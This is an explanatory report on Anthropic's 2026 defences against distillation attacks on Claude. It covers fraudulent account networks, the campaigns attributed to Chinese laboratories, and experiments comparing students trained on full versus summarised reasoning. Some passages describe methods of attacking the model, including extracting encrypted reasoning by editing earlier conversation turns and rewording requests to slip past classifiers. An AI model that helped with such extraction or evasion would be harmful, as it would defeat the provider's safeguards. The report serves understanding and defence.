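# Anthropic's October 2026 safeguards against distillation attacks on Claude

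## What Anthropic announced in October 2026

Anthropic is a California company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. On October 12, 2026, the company published a post about outsiders who collect Claude's output in bulk, without permission, to train their own models. Anthropic calls these campaigns distillation attacks and the organisations behind them distillers. It reported that new safeguards had sharply reduced what distillers obtain.

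Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that "early evidence suggests" the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent". The one-line description attached to the post makes a broader claim without that qualification, stating that Anthropic has "reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%". Reuters reported the claim on October 13, in a story that ran in India as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The story also quoted a more specific version from the company, that the number of "reasoning tokens" distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Reasoning tokens are pieces of the text that Claude writes to work through a problem before it answers.

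The percentages and the multiples express the same claim, which is Anthropic's own estimate. If distillers used to extract 1,000 reasoning tokens, a 90 percent cut leaves them with 100 and a 99 percent cut leaves them with 10, a tenfold difference. The version that mentions reasoning tokens is the most informative about what has fallen. Distillers can also train on Claude's ordinary answers, so a drop in extracted reasoning need not mean an equal drop in copied answers.

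Anthropic introduced the measures at different times, and the October post gathers their results, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. Eight months earlier, in February, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the October post as the company's first public account of how well its defences worked and what trade-offs they involved.

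### Distillation with and without permission

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company owns a large model that solves school algebra problems well but needs too much computing power to run on a phone. The company has this teacher solve 50,000 problems, then trains a small student model on the problems and worked solutions.

At each point in a solution, the student assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the student's internal numbers so that the piece the teacher wrote becomes more probable. Early on, the student might assign a 2 percent probability to "subtract 3 from both sides" at a point where the teacher took that step. After many thousands of examples, it might assign 90 percent, and it will often choose the right step on problems that were never in the training set. Training requires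 only the teacher's text, not access to its internal numbers, so a company that sells only its model's replies still exposes that model to distillation.

Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and gives the example of AI companies that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Just Security, a US publication on law and security policy, also calls it "well-established and often legitimate", and says it is appealing because the student acquires abilities for less than it would cost to train them from scratch. In the algebra example, one company owns both models, so it needs no one else's permission. When the models have different owners, the teacher's owner can agree to the distillation and set a price for it.

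Without the developer's agreement, distillation gives the same saving to a competitor. Anthropic defines distillation attacks as "covert, industrial-scale campaigns" that copy one model's abilities into another without the first developer's agreement. It adds that distillers often work through networks of fraudulent accounts. Because the definition includes scale and secrecy as well as missing permission, it excludes a hobbyist who openly trains a small model on a few hundred of Claude's answers, even if that breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

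"Distillation attack" is Anthropic's own term, which it was already using in February when it accused three Chinese laboratories of such campaigns. OpenAI prefers "adversarial distillation". In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the blogger O'Shei (2026) adopts that phrase from OpenAI's report on the subject, and Just Security uses it as well. In the campaigns that Anthropic has described, distillers send requests and pay for the replies much as other customers do, although the word "attack" suggests a break-in.

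Some Chinese commentators reject the label "distillation attack". *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a September essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic has combined three different accusations in one phrase: breaching the contract that governs use of Claude, committing fraud with fake accounts, and forwarding other people's requests to Claude without telling them. The essayist believes the aim is to have US lawmakers treat training on a model's outputs as illegal in itself, when it might otherwise remain a commercial dispute. The objection to combining the accusations has some merit, because a broken contract, a false identity and a leak of users' data harm different people and call for different remedies, and a single term makes it easy to extend outrage over one to the others. The objection is weaker against the October definition, which is based on concealment, scale and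 lack of consent and does not condemn training on outputs in general.

### One request, from question to answer

The safeguards act on the way software exchanges text with Claude. Developers' software sends requests to Claude and receives replies through an API (application programming interface). Claude reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A short common word usually takes one token, and a long or rare one takes several. Anthropic charges API customers by the token, so tokens measure both what a distiller pays for and how much text it collects.

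An accountant using a developer's accounting program might ask it why two ledgers differ by $270. The program would put the question into a request, together with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to Claude) and a list of tools Claude may use, such as a function that looks up an invoice.

Claude first writes its reasoning, which Anthropic also calls thinking. It might notice that 270 is divisible by nine, recall that a difference divisible by nine often comes from two swapped digits, search the entries for a matching pair, and find $360 in one ledger and $630 in the other. Then it writes a one-sentence answer saying that someone swapped two digits when entering the invoice.

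The API returns the answer as ordinary text and Claude's reasoning in a thinking block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the reasoning in this block is encrypted. The accountant's program can store the block and pass it on, but it has no key to decrypt it.

Developers cannot read the thinking block, but they receive it because Claude needs it again later in the conversation. If the accountant then asks whether the ledgers contain other errors of the same kind, the program sends the API the system prompt, the tools, the earlier messages, the thinking block and the new question. Claude can then read its earlier reasoning and continue from the test for swapped digits instead of working out the method again.

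This arrangement leaves a gap because Claude can read the sealed text and takes instructions from the developer who holds it. Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the part of the conversation that comes before a thinking block. Getting a model to reveal reasoning that its provider keeps hidden is called reasoning extraction. In the accountant's case, it would reveal the whole search for the error, not just the result given in the answer.

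### The safeguards

Anthropic's defences act at several points along this path:

- Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning by encrypting it, so a distiller who merely records API replies does not get the full working behind the answers.
- Under rules that Anthropic calls preserved thinking, Claude reads a returned thinking block only if the system prompt, tools and messages before it are the same as when Claude produced it.
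- Classifiers, which are models that sort requests or replies into allowed and disallowed, detect attempts to extract reasoning so that Anthropic can block them.
- Anthropic bans accounts that it links to distillation, and 许 puts the number so far in the tens of thousands.

Each of these measures has a gap that another has to cover. Encryption does little against a user who can persuade Claude to repeat the reasoning. Preserved thinking stops the user from editing the earlier conversation to do this, but a distiller can still ask in a new message for the earlier reasoning in some disguised form. The classifiers are meant to catch such requests. A distiller whose request fails can keep rewording it for as long as the account stays open, so Anthropic also bans accounts, though distillers can open new ones.

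Anthropic already had classifiers for distillation in February. It introduced preserved thinking later and in stages, starting with API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The company's 90 to 99 percent figure is fairly described as "early evidence", because when it was published the preserved thinking rule was six weeks old and many established customers were still exempt.

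### Anthropic's reasons for acting

The first reason Anthropic gives in the October post is safety. It argues that distillation lets companies build models that come close to the most capable ones, and that in practice those companies have released them "without proportionally robust safeguards". Anthropic is concerned about harm in biology and cybersecurity, where a capable model without restrictions could help someone develop a weapon or break into computer systems.

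This is plausible because of how distillation works. A model is protected partly by its training to refuse dangerous requests and partly by classifiers that its provider runs around it. A distiller keeps the answers that show the skill it wants and has little use for refusals, so the student model gets few examples of refusing. The classifiers stay on the provider's systems. Whoever trains the student can build its own protections, but may see no commercial reason to do so.

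Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, including Claude, while developing GLM-5.3. Two weeks before the October post, a group at Anthropic published tests of that model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own, meaning working attacks on software flaws from start to finish. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper also cites an assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight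 model, so account bans cannot prevent its use.

These tests are good evidence that a very capable model is in circulation with weak protections. They are weaker evidence that distillation is the cause. Zhipu could have released a model with equally weak safeguards after training it entirely on its own data, and the tests cannot show how much longer that would have taken. Distillation plausibly makes dangerous abilities spread sooner, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues add that the same abilities can help defenders secure their systems.

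Anthropic also appeals to national security. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists safety and national security among the risks that the company raised in its announcement. In the October post, Anthropic links distillation to international competition, stating that overseas laboratories have used it extensively to keep pace with US companies. Anthropic made a fuller argument in February, when it wrote that foreign laboratories could feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It also wrote that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, a claim that is part of a wider dispute over policy towards China.

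Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, because distillers can build competing products with abilities similar to Claude's using a fraction of the time and money that the original took. In the short run, though, it has an incentive to keep distillers, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens of traffic, by turning them away.

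## How distillers reach Claude and what they have taken

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Laboratories that want Claude's output despite this restriction go through resellers and spread their requests over thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had obtained over 16 million exchanges this way, each consisting of a request and its reply. By September, it was accusing seven laboratories.

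### Buying access from a reseller

Suppose a laboratory in China wants to use Claude's answers to make its own model better at fixing software bugs. It can pay a proxy network, a service that hides who is using Claude by reselling access through many accounts. The laboratory sends its request to the network, which forwards it to Claude from an account that seems to belong to a customer in Singapore. The network then passes Claude's reply back to the laboratory. Anthropic sees the account and the network's internet address, and has to work out from other clues who made the original request.

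According to Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that a developer's software sends with each request so that Anthropic knows which account to charge. A thief who has the key can send requests in the name of a legitimate company, which is then billed for them.

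Distillers are only part of the resellers' business, and many of the other customers presumably just want to use Claude. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial con cuentas falsas*, an account of the October post, reports Anthropic's estimate that proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts and sell access wherever Claude is unavailable.

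In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning about the same trade. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls the resellers a "gray market" of "transfer stations", a name that Anthropic also reports. It also describes routes that need no stolen cards. Distillers can reach US models through cloud providers, or through aggregators, which offer many developers' models over one connection and obscure who is using them. Distillers also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

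### Hydra clusters

Anthropic calls the structure behind the proxy services a "hydra cluster", a sprawling set of fraudulent accounts with traffic distributed among them. Some of the accounts are on Anthropic's own API and others are on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. The cluster has no single point of failure, so when Anthropic bans one account, another takes over its work.

The largest network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Losing 200 of them would reduce the operator's capacity by about 1 percent. Spreading requests across so many accounts also makes each one less conspicuous. A laboratory that wanted 100,000 replies a day could send five requests from each of 20,000 accounts, which is no more than a light user might send.

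This network also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An account might translate a contract for one customer and, a few minutes later, fix code for the laboratory. Anyone who examined that account alone would see a varied and fairly ordinary history.

According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group, first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. They disguised these with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. After Anthropic banned the pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second one. Anthropic also found that some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one pool can serve several distillers at once.

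### From bulk requests to a trained model

Once it has access, the laboratory in the example needs to send requests in bulk. Its software might take thousands of faulty programs, ask Claude to repair each one in nearly the same words, and store every reply. No single request looks suspicious, because repairing code is one of the most common things customers ask Claude to do. Anthropic says the overall pattern reveals a campaign, because variations on one request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting one narrow skill that is valuable for training.

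Some distillers test techniques before they collect data. One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

The simplest use of the replies is as training data, as in the algebra example, with Claude's repairs in place of the worked solutions.

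Distillers also use Claude in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Here the student writes the repairs itself. It might produce four repairs for one faulty program, and Claude might grade them 2, 3, 3 and 9 out of 10. Training then makes the choices that led to the fourth repair more likely and those that led to the other three less likely. Claude is serving as a reward model, which is a model that supplies such grades. The student never receives a repair written by Claude, but over many thousands of graded attempts it moves towards work that Claude rates highly.

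Claude's grading helps distillers judge work that they can't test automatically. A laboratory can run a repaired program to see whether it works, but it has no similar test for whether an essay is well argued or a plan is sensible. Human experts can judge these, but they are slow and expensive. Distillers can also use Claude to write the exercises. Anthropic says some campaigns aim to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

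### The February disclosure

Anthropic's February post concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese developers that release their own models. The 16 million exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 percent.

DeepSeek's campaign was small, at over 150,000 exchanges, but varied. It sought reasoning across many kinds of task and used Claude as a reward model to grade work against written criteria. It also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, in forms that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. The accounts sent synchronized traffic, with identical patterns and shared payment methods.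 Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the information sent alongside a request's text.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. It sought material on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task in many steps. It also sought material for building agents that operate a computer. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and the variety made it harder for Anthropic to recognise a coordinated operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of its senior staff.

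MiniMax collected the most, over 13 million exchanges, and concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and technical infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

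Many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so the switch proves little about who was behind the accounts. It does show how quickly a distiller can move to a new model once it has a system for sending requests and storing replies. Distillers can therefore start copying each improvement almost as soon as Anthropic sells it.

### Larger campaigns from spring to summer

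Anthropic's next major accusation was against Alibaba. *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (葉, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee on June 10. Anthropic told them that entities linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

The September report gives much larger numbers. It covers campaigns that Anthropic detected after February and attributes them "with high confidence" to seven companies. The table lists the September counts beside the earlier ones.

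| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | no figure | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | no figure | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | no figure | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
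| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | no figure | no figure | |

DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold, and the second count covers only two weeks. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of what a distiller gained, because one exchange may yield a single grade and another a long piece of reasoning and code.

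Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest it has measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The operators sought Claude's written reasoning on software engineering, agentic tasks and other long pieces of work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude in its own research, for instance to help build reinforcement learning environments for its models.

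Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers, which let the companies collect exchanges without inventing the questions. Somebody who asked Kimi a question could receive Claude's reply under Kimi's name. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests this way in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus, one of Anthropic's more powerful model lines. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged five or six requests per day, which would hardly stand out. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

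DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers who used its models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude. Real customers' work has an advantage over invented exercises because it contains the messy problems that people want solved.

The practice also exposed those customers' data to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded one person's surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working login credentials. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

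Xiaomi, best known for its phones, saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts to produce training data. Customers did not receive Claude's answers. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one MiMo model to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could use. The only evidence it gives is that most of the traffic began as the trial was ending, but Xiaomi could also have run an ordinary promotion and decided afterward to use the records.

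Some resellers and other intermediaries record their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime, an AI company, bought such transcripts and used them in training. A buyer can do this without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic can try to stop an intermediary from collecting more transcripts, but it cannot recall those already sold.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax runs its own reselling service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models. The inference is not very strong, since customers in China can get Chinese models without a reseller and any proxy network would have reason to specialise in American ones.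 The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the link.

### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Zhipu used Claude both to generate training data and to process it. Over ten days it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. It then sent captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up for training its GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning system in a ten-day period in June. It attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period and says most of them served to clean distilled material. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' outputs, filter training data and write tasks with solutions. Much of Zhipu's total was therefore processing, so it must have taken well under 3.4 million fresh examples from Claude.

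Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of known software flaws to make capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US laboratory's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

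According to the September account, Zhipu had the other laboratory's model solve the hacking challenges and used Claude primarily to grade its responses. This qualifies Anthropic's October statement that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, because the solutions came mainly from a competitor's model. Accurate grading is still useful for training a student model, since it identifies which solutions are worth learning.

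The episode also shows the limits of protecting one model at a time. Fable's safeguards apparently worked, and Zhipu went elsewhere.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges that pass through a given set of accounts. Its claims about who controls those accounts are harder to verify because they rely on inference. Its claims about what a company did with the replies are harder still to verify, because Anthropic sees little of that activity.

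Anthropic listed four kinds of evidence for the February cases: correlations between internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The matches to named researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot are the most persuasive, since they connect the traffic to people at a particular company. Shared payment methods connect accounts only to each other, and accounts in a proxy network may simply have the same reseller. If the same accounts in a mixed pool carry requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well as ordinary customers, Anthropic has to divide the traffic between them, and a mistake would inflate one company's total and reduce another's.

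The September report describes the campaigns in more detail but explains less about how Anthropic identified each company. Outsiders cannot repeat the matching in either case, because Anthropic describes the metadata without publishing it. Anthropic is the only source for the exchange and account totals, the secret forwarding by Moonshot and DeepSeek, MiniMax's shell company, and Zhipu's reasons for abandoning Fable. It is also the only source for most of what it reports about training, though it sometimes saw some of that work directly. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

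The three US agencies support the general picture. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude and from the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies also list the models each company targeted. Their executive summary doesn't count each company's exchanges with Claude, so it can't confirm Anthropic's figures. The agencies also may not have reached their conclusions independently, because Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with the authorities. However, StepFun is missing from the September report, and Xiaomi and SenseTime are missing from the agencies' summary, which suggests that the agencies did more than copy Anthropic's list.

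An official accusation in July had less evidence behind it. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), published the next day, reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report strengthened the general case against Moonshot but did not support this charge. It describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

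The accused companies have said little about the facts. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations and that DeepSeek had not answered a query sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, the expert who rebutted Anthropic in that article, attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

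China's Ministry of Commerce has denied the US agencies' allegations in general terms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic does not dispute that description of distillation, and the ministry's defence does not address the fake accounts, stolen payment details or secret forwarding of customers' requests.

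## Why Claude's reasoning is worth more to a copier than its answers

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all sought the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许 reports that, according to Anthropic, distillers are more interested in this text than in Claude's final output. In February, Anthropic had already described a later, more targeted phase of Moonshot's campaign, in which Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning. Distillers want the reasoning because a student model learns more from the steps of a solution than from its result.

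### What a student learns from the steps

Imagine a calendar program that shows some events on the wrong day. Someone in London enters a concert for January 12, and users in Los Angeles see it on January 11. A distiller sends Claude the code and asks for a repair. Claude's answer is one changed line, which makes the program store a plain date instead of a date with a time. The reasoning before it might go like this:

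1. Users in London see the right day and users in Los Angeles see the wrong one, so the error depends on location.
2. Britain and the United States write dates in different orders, which could confuse the program. But the code always puts the year first, so that is not the cause.
3. The program stores each event as midnight in London, when it is still 4 p.m. on the previous day in Los Angeles. That explains the error.
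4. A concert's date should be the same for every reader, so the program should store the date without a time.

If the distiller keeps only the answer, training makes the student more likely to produce the changed line after the faulty code. The example shows none of the steps between several hundred lines of code and the right repair, so the student may learn a crude association, such as removing the time whenever a calendar goes wrong. That would fix a near copy of this program but break one that lists train departures.

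When the reasoning is included, the student can learn from every step, and each step follows from the text just before it. Once the student has read that the error depends on location, a check for time zones is fairly easy to predict. Over thousands of such examples, it learns to compare the cases that work with the cases that fail, and to drop a suspicion when the code contradicts it. Those habits also help with bugs unrelated to dates. The student also learns from the false lead in step 2, which doesn't appear in the answer.

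The student also learns to write out its own steps when given a new problem, and it can use each written step to work out the next. A student trained only on answers learns to reply immediately, without the help of those intermediate steps.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a student model can learn from a teacher's text alone. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), the company had its large reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections. It filtered them for correctness and readability, then trained six smaller open models on them, without using reinforcement learning on the students. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was ordinary distillation, but the same method works on reasoning that a distiller has taken from someone else.

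### From full reasoning to a summary or nothing

Anthropic's first measure against this was to stop showing customers Claude's full reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its complete reasoning through the API, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. OpenAI also shows customers only summaries of the reasoning from its o-series models, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich.

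Anthropic's developer help page *Thinking* sets out the current rules. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the API returns a summary of the model's reasoning by default, and the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. From Opus 4.7 onwards, including every Claude 5 model, the API returns no readable reasoning by default. Developers can still switch the summary on, but no setting returns the original text, which stays encrypted in the thinking block.

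Anthropic says it leaves the reasoning empty by default mainly so that answers start sooner. This adds little protection, because a distiller can switch the summary on as easily as anyone else. The protection comes from summarising the reasoning, which a separate model does while Claude is still working.

For the calendar bug, a summary might say that Claude ruled out the date format and then found that midnight in London falls on the previous day in Los Angeles. That summary leaves out the comparison that started the search and the reason for the final choice, but it still reveals the cause and one false lead.

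A summary of Claude's reasoning on an easy problem can include nearly all of that reasoning. In an example on Anthropic's help page, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists all three divisions that lead to the answer, 21. A student model would lose almost nothing by training on this summary instead of the full reasoning. On a long coding task, the reasoning may run to thousands of words, so a summary has to leave out much more.

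### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested how much a distiller loses by having only the summaries. It took a pretrained Claude model, one that had already learned from a large general collection of text, and trained it on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the model scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8 percent when trained on summaries instead. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real open-source projects, in which a model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass.

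The student trained on full reasoning solved 402 problems and the student trained on summaries solved 359, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The failure rate rose from 19.6 percent with full reasoning to 28.2 percent with summaries, an increase of more than two-fifths. Small differences in reliability also add up over a long job. If a job consisted of five such problems and each had to succeed, the student with full reasoning would finish about 34 percent of the time and the student with summaries about 19 percent, assuming that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

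Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* puts the teacher's score at 88.6 percent, citing the model's system card, which is Anthropic's own account of the model's abilities and risks. Training on summaries left the student 16.8 points short of its teacher, and training on the full reasoning left it 8.2 points short. The hidden text therefore closed about half of the gap left by the summaries, provided that Anthropic ran the test the same way each time.

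The test had 500 problems, so chance in which problems were included is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The standard error of the difference is roughly 2.7 points, about a third of the gap. But chance in training can also make two students differ, and 许 doesn't report how many times Anthropic repeated the experiment or how many examples each student was trained on. If both trained on the same number of problems, the one given full reasoning trained on far more text, and the extra quantity may explain some of its advantage.

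The account also lacks two scores that would make the result easier to interpret. One is the student's score before any distillation, which would show how much the summaries taught it. The other is its score after training on answers alone, which would show what a distiller could still get if Anthropic stopped providing summaries. Still, 71.8 percent is a high score for a student that never saw the original reasoning, so summaries make Claude harder to copy well but still give a distiller plenty to learn from.

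OpenAI also declared in February that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws make 80.4 percent a far weaker measure of skill, but they matter less for a comparison between two students that start from the same model, because whatever that model had memorised should help both.

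Memorised problems may hide part of the difference. If both students could solve 100 of the 500 from memory, they would score 75.5 and about 64.8 percent on the other 400, a gap of nearly 11 points. Memorisation could also bias the result in the other direction. If Opus 4.8 remembered details of some solutions, its full reasoning could pass them to the student while a summary left them out, and some of the gap would then reflect leaked answers instead of better teaching. Repeating the test on newer problems would settle this.

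### How the result compares with other studies

In independent experiments, student models learned best from full reasoning, but how much they lost without it varied widely. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open models each solve about 283,000 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Two other models then shortened the reasoning to 9 to 21 percent of its length while trying to keep the essential steps. Training on the full reasoning produced the most accurate student in every combination of teacher, student and training method. One student with 9 billion parameters, when trained on the shortened reasoning, kept 96 percent of the accuracy it reached with the full version.

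*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares training on full reasoning with training on final answers alone, using mathematics problems. Its student models were much smaller, and those trained only on answers did very badly. The table shows one student from each study beside Anthropic's.

| Experiment | Test | Full reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Answers only |
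|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported by 许 | Software problems | 80.4% | 71.8% | not reported |
| Griot and colleagues, 9-billion student | Mixed questions | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 1.5-billion student | School arithmetic | 74.9% | not tested | 6.1% |

The gaps within each row are more useful than the scores themselves, which can't be compared across rows because the tests and students differ. Griot and colleagues' other students lost about 2 to 8.5 points when trained on reasoning shortened by the better of the two compressing models. Anthropic's gap of 8.6 points is at the top of that range, which is plausible for long software tasks, where a summary can leave out more. Anthropic's summaries are also meant for people to read, whereas Griot and colleagues asked for text that would preserve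 the logic.

The 6.1 percent probably exaggerates the value of reasoning. A small model trained on bare answers learns to stop working problems out, so it can lose that ability. Griot and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained whole models on answers alone. One student model began giving two-token replies, and others kept writing until they reached the length limit. A distiller who saw such results would change the training method before giving up on answers. Answers to software problems also contain more information than answers to arithmetic problems, because they include the repaired code.

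The more serious doubt about summaries is whether distillers can fill in the missing reasoning afterwards. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. The distiller gives a weak, freely available model the summary and the final answer, and has it write out a full line of reasoning that could connect them. For the calendar bug, the model might invent a comparison between users in Paris and New York. The invented steps can differ from Claude's as long as they are useful for training.

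In that study, the student trained first on the expanded summaries and then with reinforcement learning. It performed about as well as a student that had started from the original reasoning, and both did better than one that had skipped distillation. This makes sense if the copied text mainly gives the student a good start and the student learns the rest through reinforcement learning. Moonshot's attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggest that distillers had a similar idea by February.

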